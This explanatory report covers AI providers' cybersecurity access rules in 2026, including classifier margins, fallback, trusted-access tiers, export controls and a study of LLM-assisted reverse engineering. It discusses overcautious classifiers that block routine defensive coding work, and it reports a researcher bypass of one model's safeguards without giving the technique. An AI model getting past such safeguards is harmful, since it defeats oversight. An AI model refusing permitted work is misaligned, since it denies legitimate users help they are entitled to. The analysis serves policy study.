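| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, bug bounties, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
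| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Malware reverse engineering, secure coding, fixing known flaws, debugging, incident response, education | Allow |

Anthropic places malware reverse engineering in its benign category, alongside patching and log analysis, and regards blocks there as likely false positives. But it prohibits modifying malware. Analysts sometimes have to alter a sample, for instance to disable a check that stops it from running in a lab, so one session could include both benign and prohibited requests. Reverse engineering legitimate software is not on any of the four lists.

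Requests about the 16-byte label function from the first section fall into several categories. Finding the length mistake is probably low-risk dual use, because many models could spot it. Correcting the comparison is benign, but turning the overwritten byte into an attack is exploit development, which is high-risk. The lists have no separate entry for a minimal proof of concept, such as a 16-character label that only shows the overflow.

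Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding a flaw only if other widely available models couldn't find it. As those models improve, work that Anthropic blocks today should move into the low-risk category, even if Fable doesn't change.

### The safety margin and the fallback

These categories describe what Anthropic intends, but a classifier can only estimate which one a request belongs to. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe, which means blocking some that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch because the company wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

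The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may only get an answer that the company already considered low-risk. But it inconveniences people with ordinary questions, and this problem grew again when Anthropic, after a US government order in June, trained a new classifier that flags harmless coding work more often.

Fable falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 for offensive-security requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back often triggers another fallback because the flagged message is still in the conversation. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

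Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but API customers have to set it up. Without it, a flagged request ends with a stop code, which could interrupt an agent partway through a long analysis. Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request that it blocks before any output, but it does charge for such blocks in biology and two other areas, where it says false positives are rarest.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have narrower restrictions. Three kinds of work may fall back to Opus 4.8: exploit generation, penetration testing and "binary-based vulnerability scanning". Users may still scan source code for flaws. A defender with the C version of the label function can therefore ask what is wrong with it, but the same question about the decompiled version may go to a weaker model. Anthropic gives no reason for this distinction on its help page. The company may treat missing source code as a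 sign that the software belongs to someone else. It often does, but defenders also have good reason to examine some software that isn't theirs, such as the software in abandoned hospital equipment and unknown files.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's trusted-access program had a single level until October 6, 2026, when the company replaced it with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these terms:

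| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Authorized tests of critical infrastructure, highest-severity techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
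| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The new tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Opus 5.5 help page lists that model as excluded from the program, but the program page probably gives the current rule. The tiers don't cover Fable, so an approved defender who wants a model of that class uses Mythos.

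To apply for Defense Access, an individual must show a government photo ID and describe the planned work, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organization must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that its accounts use multi-factor authentication and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

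Red Team Access requires proof that the applicant does offensive work for a living. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recognized testing accreditation or a recent credit for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
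- at least two testers with offensive-security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

An in-house team must document its employer's security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. All applicants for this tier must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices and outbound network connections involved.

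Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application together with the US government. Applicants have to show that they are authorized to test systems such as power grids, and name the work that Red Team Access still blocks. Running a power grid is not enough on its own to qualify.

A freelance bug-bounty hunter can obtain Defense Access but nothing higher. Defense Access covers "validation", while exploit development requires Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't define where validation ends, so it is unclear whether Defense Access covers the proof of concept that bounty reports usually include.

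Approval normally covers only internal work, which includes independent bug-bounty research. A consultancy that wants to use Claude for a client needs a second approval. If it provides a managed service, the client may receive only finished results that the consultancy's staff have reviewed. Serving customers without this second approval is grounds for removal.

Anthropic generally requires enrolled users to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organizations with an existing exemption can avoid retention for internal work. For everyone else, retention adds to the confidentiality problem that hosted models already pose for client work.

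In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. This list is much shorter than Fable's prohibited category and does not mention, for example, evading antivirus software, which red teams often do when they imitate an attacker. Red Team Access covers adversary emulation and offensive tools, so it probably permits some of what Fable blocks for everyone, but Anthropic does not list the exceptions.

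Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. The company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Some customers can use Mythos 5 but cannot prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, and that a product which returns only a patch or an alert is much safer. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for enterprise customers, has therefore run on Mythos 5 since August 21. It scans the customer's own code repositories, so it offers little to a researcher who has only a binary.

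### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the problem with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone planning to patch the code or to attack it. OpenAI responded by verifying users. Individuals could confirm their identity to reduce friction, while organizations that needed more permissive models could apply by invitation. OpenAI still prohibited data theft, malware creation and unauthorized testing.

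On April 14, OpenAI explicitly added reverse engineering to the program with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. OpenAI offered it for analyzing compiled software for malware and vulnerabilities without the source code. Vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers got it first. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named participants including Cisco, CrowdStrike and several large banks. OpenAI had also given the model to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes.

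For a few weeks, OpenAI presented binary analysis as a feature of a specialized model. On May 7, it began allowing any approved defender to do this work with the ordinary GPT-5.5, and it reserved the new GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as penetration testing.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access. OpenAI asked for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a widely used web library. The default version blocked or declined the request, while the version for approved defenders wrote a working demonstration and a vulnerable server to test it on locally. The defenders' version declined to try the exploit on a live target, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the other approved level, built the tool to do so.

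On August 10 OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced offensive testing, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol. The company then measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

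- GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards completed 1.5 percent.
- GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0 percent.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent.

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all the refusals of these requests came from the model's own training. Defenders who join Blue to write exploits will get little help. But the test covers only advanced, largely offensive requests and doesn't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or patch checking.

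### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI placed tighter limits on Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under the company's definition, a model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. In September, OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security abilities to a small test group and then to Daybreak Blue, but by November only Red members had access to them.

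Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a Blue member often has to choose between the latest model and a more permissive one. Red reduces refusals on all of these models and adds GPT-5.6 Cyber. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rates Critical, requires a further approval.

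OpenAI lets individuals apply only for Blue, with a few exceptions. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and, since October 1, use a physical security key. Red is for approved organizations. Even after approval, the looser safeguards are off by default, and users of newer models must turn them on for each request. With explicit permission, members may test systems they don't own, but they may not pass their access on to customers.

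In April OpenAI wrote that it wanted clear, objective criteria and did not think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its current access criteria leave it more discretion than that. They include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which an unknown researcher would find hard to prove.

OpenAI's list for people without approval covers threat modeling, secure code review, patching and general defensive work. Malware analysis first appears under Blue. Anthropic lets ordinary users review code, patch known issues and triage security alerts. It treats malware reverse engineering as benign on Fable, but it tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates on routine security tasks.

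### Google's rules

Google has relied more on controlling who gets a model. On July 21, 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which would be available only to governments and trusted partners, citing the model's dual-use nature. These users would access it through CodeMender, Google's system for finding and patching flaws.

In September Google started the Fairwind Program, with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the program is open to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, health-care providers and telecommunications services as examples of priority defenders. Independent researchers would probably find it harder to get access from Google than from Anthropic or OpenAI, which both have a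 way for individuals to get it.

Google then extended this approach to its general-purpose models. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Fairwind members got Gemini 4 Argon first, without the usual guardrails. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that defenders also got early access to Gemini 4 Carbon in late October. Early access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model, but it doesn't determine what ordinary users may ask once the model is public.

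### Why these rules stop at a downloaded model

Almost every layer described here depends on the provider running the model, so classifiers, fallback and account review don't apply to an open-weight model on a researcher's own machine. A license can still forbid certain uses, but the developer would have to learn of a violation some other way. Like NSA with Ghidra, the developer doesn't see what people do with the software on their own machines.

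An open-weight model still has its trained refusals, but they are weaker because anyone with the parameters and enough skill can train it further to change how it responds. A company that hosts such a model for customers can add its own filters, but a user who dislikes them can run the same model elsewhere.

### Four tasks compared

The table shows how Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, as of late 2026, apply to four steps in a researcher's work. It leaves out Google, whose announcements mainly concern who gets access to its models. "Unclear" marks cases that the published rules do not settle. A safeguard may mistakenly block a task that the rules allow.

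| Task | IDA Pro or Ghidra | Default hosted assistant | Verified account | Local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a decompiled function | Shows the code for any program; the analyst interprets it | Unclear. Anthropic's benign list names only malware; OpenAI lists reverse engineering under Daybreak | OpenAI: yes, but the tier is unclear. Anthropic: unclear for ordinary software | Yes; quality depends on the model |
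| Analyze malware | Decompiles any sample; the analyst interprets it | Anthropic: yes on Fable. OpenAI: unclear, since it lists this work under Blue | Yes, with Defense Access or Daybreak Blue | No provider filter; the model may refuse |
| Confirm that a flaw is reachable | Provides cross-references, and a debugger for the analyst's own test | Unclear. Both companies allow code review but do not say how far testing may go | Anthropic: yes, with Defense Access. OpenAI: yes with Red, unclear with Blue | No provider filter; the model may refuse or get it wrong |
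| Write a working exploit | Does not write one; nothing stops the analyst from doing so | No. Anthropic blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model; OpenAI reserves this work for Red | Organizations with Red Team Access or Daybreak Red; generally not individuals | No provider filter; the model may refuse or lack the skill |

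## Export controls on security tools and on AI models

A provider decides who may use its hosted model, but a government can overrule that decision. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which require a license to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Governments had already applied such controls to hacking tools in 2013, and it took four years to get the wording changed. Both times, security researchers complained that the controls covered ordinary defensive work.

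### The 2013 control on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. Each member then has to write the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members added tools for breaking into computers, under the new term "intrusion software".

According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, intrusion software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. The 16-character label that overflows the buffer in the first section's example would probably not qualify, because it defeats no protection, but an exploit that got past the system's defenses and used the overflow to run an attacker's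 code would qualify.

The members restricted the products that generate, deliver or control intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. They also restricted "technology", which here means the technical information needed to develop intrusion software. The restriction on technology caused most of the trouble for researchers, because explaining how an exploit works is a large part of reporting a flaw.

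In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. Its proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a license to export restricted tools and technology anywhere except Canada. The tools included penetration-testing products, and the technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers." BIS promised to look favorably on some exports, such as those to the British and Australian governments. But it would normally have refused a license for anything that had or supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the maker doesn't yet know about.

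### Why researchers objected

US export rules do not cover published information, so a researcher would not have needed a license to post an exploit on a public website. Explaining the same exploit privately to a foreign manufacturer might have required one, even though private reporting gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw.

Critics quoted in SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* warned that a researcher might "export" a flaw without sending anything abroad. Researchers often report flaws to a company's anonymous address without knowing who will read the message, and it might count as an export if a foreign employee opened it. The critics also feared that companies could not share threat data promptly with their own foreign affiliates. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec, FireEye and other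 software vendors objected that the definition covered legitimate security products that hook into a system and modify its code.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments on its 2015 proposal. In *Information Security Controls* (2021), the agency acknowledged that the comments had revealed "serious issues concerning scope and implementation". It dropped the proposal, and the US government went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate. The proposal never took effect, so nobody could test the researchers' warnings by counting the reports it delayed. Still, an agency rarely concedes this much about its own draft, which suggests that the problem with the wording was real.

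### The 2017 exemptions and the US rule

The members published three changes in December 2017. They narrowed the entries for tools by referring to "command and control" of intrusion software, and they exempted products limited to basic software updates. Most importantly for researchers, they also exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

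Both exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose. For vulnerability disclosure, the sender must be trying to get the flaw fixed, and the recipient must be responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. Rob Joyce, who was then White House cybersecurity coordinator and later presented Ghidra for the NSA, praised the changes in an interview with CyberScoop.

BIS put the revised control into a US rule in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement. The rule created a license exception that lets exporters send the restricted tools to most destinations without applying for a license. The exception excludes embargoed countries, and exports to government users in several groups of countries generally still require a license. An exporter also loses the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorization.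 OpenAI's usage policy for approved security users has a similar test.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) answered many of the earlier worries. Exploits are not on the new control list, so a researcher may send one privately to a foreign vendor without a license. Companies do not have to give the government details of a zero-day flaw to get a license for something else. A tester who runs penetration-testing software for an overseas client from a server in the United States is not exporting it, because the software stays on the server. BIS also wrote that its regulations cover goods, software and technology but not services. That position is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's decision four years later to restrict access to a model that runs on its provider's computers.

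### How the control treats Ghidra and IDA

Ghidra falls outside the intrusion-software control for two independent reasons. First, the definition excludes debuggers and "Software Reverse Engineering" tools, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in its 2015 proposal. Second, US export regulations do not apply to software that its owner has published, and NSA's public release of Ghidra almost certainly counts as publication.

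Only the first reason helps a commercial disassembler such as IDA Pro, because Hex-Rays sells it under license to screened customers. The exclusion keeps reverse-engineering tools out of the definition of intrusion software, but it does not remove other controls, such as those on encryption or sanctioned customers. BIS did not classify IDA or any other named disassembler in the proposal, the 2021 rule or the FAQs. Hex-Rays is a Belgian company, so it must also follow Belgian and EU export law.

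Even at its broadest, the 2013 control did not cover disassemblers. Researchers could analyze any binary, and could face legal trouble only if they sent certain results or tools to someone else.

### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by News Times, Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

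The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Such a notice can also cover "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. US rules treat these as exports to the person's home country. The order therefore applied to foreign users in California as well as in Canada, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that a control on the model's weights (its trained parameters) could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

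The government had ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners, but the company cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic gave the time of the letter as 5:21 p.m. and said it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Hex-Rays could probably have sorted its individual buyers by nationality because it checks their identities, but a chat service with many millions of users could not do so that Friday evening.

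Business customers also had to find out where they were using the models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that internal tools and automated agents might be sending requests to Fable without anyone logging in. The firm called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons.

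### The dispute over the Amazon report

The order came after Amazon researchers reported getting past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. He did not discuss the researchers' report in technical terms.

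David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave a fuller version of the government's case. As Rozenshtein summarizes it, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and the government used export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

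Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but disputed its importance. It said Fable had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the company gave the same problems to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model.

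This is the most relevant evidence in the dispute because it concerns uplift, meaning what an attacker would gain beyond other available tools. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, while its newest product was off the market and it was preparing a stock offering. The tests also cover only what the Amazon researchers demonstrated, so they can't rule out that a more determined person could have taken the same bypass further. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, doubted that the bypass went very far. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming Fable could search an entire operating-system kernel for flaws.

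Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, made a different argument. She had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar control and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the Amazon report privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the report described ordinary defensive work: finding flaws, fixing them, and testing whether the fixes hold. In her view, nobody could remove the model's ability to do this work without making it worse at repairing software.

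Moussouris is persuasive about what defenders need, but her argument doesn't settle whether the behavior was safe. Attackers also have to find a flaw and confirm it is real, so the same answer can help either side. If the model gives attackers something no other tool provides, a government could reasonably worry even if most users are defenders. Her case is much stronger if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right.

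### The open letter and the questions from Congress

Stamos organized an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The Reuters story reported more than 80 signers on June 14, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 by June 16. People kept adding their names, so the later figure is the better one to use.

The signers conceded that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that they were "uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They also said Fable's safeguards were so sensitive that security workers had joked about them on launch day. The letter is good evidence of what experienced defenders thought about these models and the precedent, but weak evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris wrote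 that her fellow signers had not read it.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the order. They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to one model and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). These were the right questions, because the government had not restricted OpenAI's comparable security product. Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist earlier that year.

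Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). S&P Global's report on the hearing includes no results from that evaluation. Kessler also said BIS had not put the order through an interagency review and did not need to.

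### How the order ended

The government eased the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable.

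On June 30 Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what the company had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four proposed criteria is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow. The Amazon finding would score low on that criterion, based on Anthropic's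 own test results.

### What the new classifier blocks

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to stop the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It also says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

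The 99 percent figure applies to one technique. It doesn't measure how well the classifier handles others or how much harm it prevents. According to Anthropic, the technique had only reached into the safety margin of probably harmless requests. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Unless that model's own safeguards also block the requests, the classifier probably adds little security against these particular flaws.

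Anthropic gave no figure for the added false positives, so outsiders can't weigh the harm against the benefit. Moussouris considered the harm too great. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that most of the organizations that most need help will never qualify for Mythos. She also expected other US companies to make their safeguards more sensitive so that the government would not single them out. One company's response isn't enough to establish whether that has happened across the industry, but providers have a clear incentive to do it, because they may lose the right to serve their customers if they block too little, whereas blocking too much annoys those customers.

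### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law fits a program that someone sends abroad better than a model that stays on its provider's servers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS's 2022 answer about penetration testing from a US server followed the same reasoning. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

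Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using the model to having a binary that can be reverse-engineered. The deemed-export rule covers source code but excludes object code, the form found in binaries. A company may therefore give a binary to a foreign employee in the United States without "exporting" it, even though a skilled analyst could recover much of the program's logic. The government might argue that users can extract Fable's abilities by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. But it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make access to it a controlled release when the possibility of decompiling a binary doesn't make sharing the binary one.

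The government could have replied that some of a model's answers count as technology, which export rules define broadly as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein found this argument plausible for dangerous outputs, but thought a ban on all foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters did not work. Lutnick's order named the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the government lifted it a week later.

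### How far the comparison with Wassenaar goes

Moussouris presents the two controls as the same mistake, and she is right that both covered defensive work. But in 2015 people could read a definition, find the wording that covered vulnerability reports, and suggest changes before anything took effect. The 2026 order named two products without giving criteria that other developers could apply to their own models, and defenders could object only after they had lost access.

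The Wassenaar members ended up exempting defensive purposes, whereas Anthropic got its models back after adding a filter that blocks more defensive requests. The Wassenaar exemption would be difficult to copy into a classifier, because a researcher who reports a flaw knows whether the recipient is responsible for fixing it, while a classifier works mainly from the text of a request. Trusted-access programs come closer to the exemption because they also check the user.

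Moussouris's other comparison, with encryption in the 1990s, fits the new classifier somewhat better. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition, so companies shipped browsers with weak encryption, and attackers benefited. In both cases a company weakened its product under government pressure. But weak encryption exposed people's data directly, while an overcautious classifier slows down repairs, and defenders can still use another tool.

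A government also has much more power over a hosted service than over published software. Anthropic switched off Fable worldwide within hours. If the NSA took Ghidra off its website, every existing copy would still work. The same is true of open-weight models, which is why Moussouris argues that export controls mostly restrain the side that follows them. She notes that Chinese developers kept working with GPT-5.5 and other capable models while Fable was unavailable.

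That argument also weakens her claim about the harm to defenders, who could switch to GPT-5.5 too. If other models were nearly as good as Fable, the shutdown hindered neither side much. If Fable was much better, defenders lost more, but the government also had more reason to worry about who was using it. Nobody has published a count of the repairs the order delayed or the attacks it prevented during its 18 days, so it isn't clear which was the case.

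## Studies of what an assistant adds to the analyst's work

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about how much the model added to what people could already do. Measuring that for a security researcher who has IDA Pro or Ghidra means comparing their work with and without an assistant alongside the tool. The most careful public comparison is *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. EURECOM and its two partner universities recorded 48 people reverse engineering for a total of 109 hours.

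### An experiment with 48 analysts

In the study's initial survey of 153 practitioners, about two thirds said language models sometimes helped with reverse engineering, roughly a quarter found them clearly useful, and fewer than one in ten did not find them useful. Respondents complained that wrong answers wasted their time and that the models did worse on code that was large, mathematical or obfuscated (deliberately made hard to analyze).

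Fifty-one of these respondents then took part in an experiment, and the researchers kept the results of 48. Half called themselves experts and half novices. The novices averaged two years of experience and the experts six, and the recruits included students who had taken courses such as malware analysis. "Novice" here therefore means someone in training rather than a complete beginner.

Each participant analyzed two small programs written for the study: an encrypted file manager and a server that accepts commands over a network. Each program had 26 functions and contained planted weaknesses that let an outsider read a protected file. Participants had to explain in writing how someone could read the file.

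Each participant analyzed two programs in IDA Pro and had an assistant built into IDA for one of them, chosen at random. The difference between the two conditions therefore reflects what the assistant added to IDA. The assistant could summarize a function, suggest names, identify known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions in a chat window.

Two researchers independently scored each explanation from 0 to 8, with points for details such as recognizing an encryption algorithm. They agreed completely on 82 of the 96 explanations. The study's main measure, the "understanding rate", is the score divided by the minutes spent.

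### What novices and experts gained

With the assistant, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute. The researchers reported a statistically significant gain of about 98 percent (p = 0.03), presumably calculated from unrounded figures. Assisted novices no longer differed significantly from experts, whose rate barely changed with the assistant.

The 98 percent figure is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, where the researchers check that the self-described experts really were better, they give the novices' unassisted rate as 0.06. A rise from 0.06 to 0.07 would be a much smaller gain, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The measure also rewards speed, since someone who stops after 20 minutes with two points gets the same rate as someone who needs 80 minutes for all eight. With 24 people in each group, failing to find a difference between assisted novices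 and experts doesn't prove that they performed equally well.

Results also varied widely around the average, with some novices doing extremely well with the assistant and others making almost no progress. Novices made up five of the ten participants with the highest rates when using it, and nine of the ten with the lowest. The best performers didn't ask more questions overall, but they asked them early. Nine of the top ten asked the assistant all their questions about a function the first time they opened it. This may be partly a result of their success, because someone who understands a function straight away has no reason to ask again.

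With the assistant, experts worked more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented standard algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, but took more than three times as long on two functions with custom logic. Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that the assistant had helped them understand functions faster. For the experts, this was true of the standard functions but not of the whole job, which is a good reason to be careful with studies that rely on analysts' own estimates of time saved.

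### Mistakes the assistant introduced

Twenty of the 96 explanations contained at least one false statement about the program. Ten came from people with the assistant and ten from people without it, so the assistant didn't make mistakes more common overall.

The assistant did introduce one kind of mistake that nobody made without it. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow in the server program, which the assistant had suggested when they asked for vulnerabilities. They spent more than three times the average time on the functions involved. Analysts normally test a suspected overflow by running the program, but the participants couldn't do that or use a debugger, so false leads probably lasted longer in the study than they would in normal work.

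Participants who used the vulnerability search more tended to understand the program less. The search may not have caused this, because people who are stuck may be more likely to try it. Participants used it only 34 times but requested summaries 625 times. One novice concluded that they were "better off searching for the vulnerability" themselves.

The assistant also added many names, types and comments, raising the average total from 54 to 84 for experts and from 41 to 67 for novices. Only the ones participants wrote themselves were associated with better understanding. The researchers suspect that choosing a name makes the analyst decide what a function does, and that accepting a suggested name skips this step. The assistant named standard algorithms correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people, but had no advantage on other functions.

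### What the novices' gain means for trainees and attackers

The result is encouraging for defenders in training, because a student who can follow an unfamiliar program at close to an expert's pace can be useful much sooner. However, the researchers didn't retest the novices without the assistant, so they couldn't tell whether the novices had learned anything. One expert in the study worried that novices would "reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on."

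An attacker with two years of practice would presumably get the same help with reading code. The study is much weaker evidence about people with no skills, because none took part. Participants also only had to describe how to reach the protected file, not build anything to do it. The assistant helped least with finding flaws, where an unskilled attacker most needs help.

Given this pattern, blocking an assistant like this one would hurt trainees the most and experts very little. Verification doesn't fully solve that problem, because most trainees don't yet have the professional record that Anthropic's higher tiers require.

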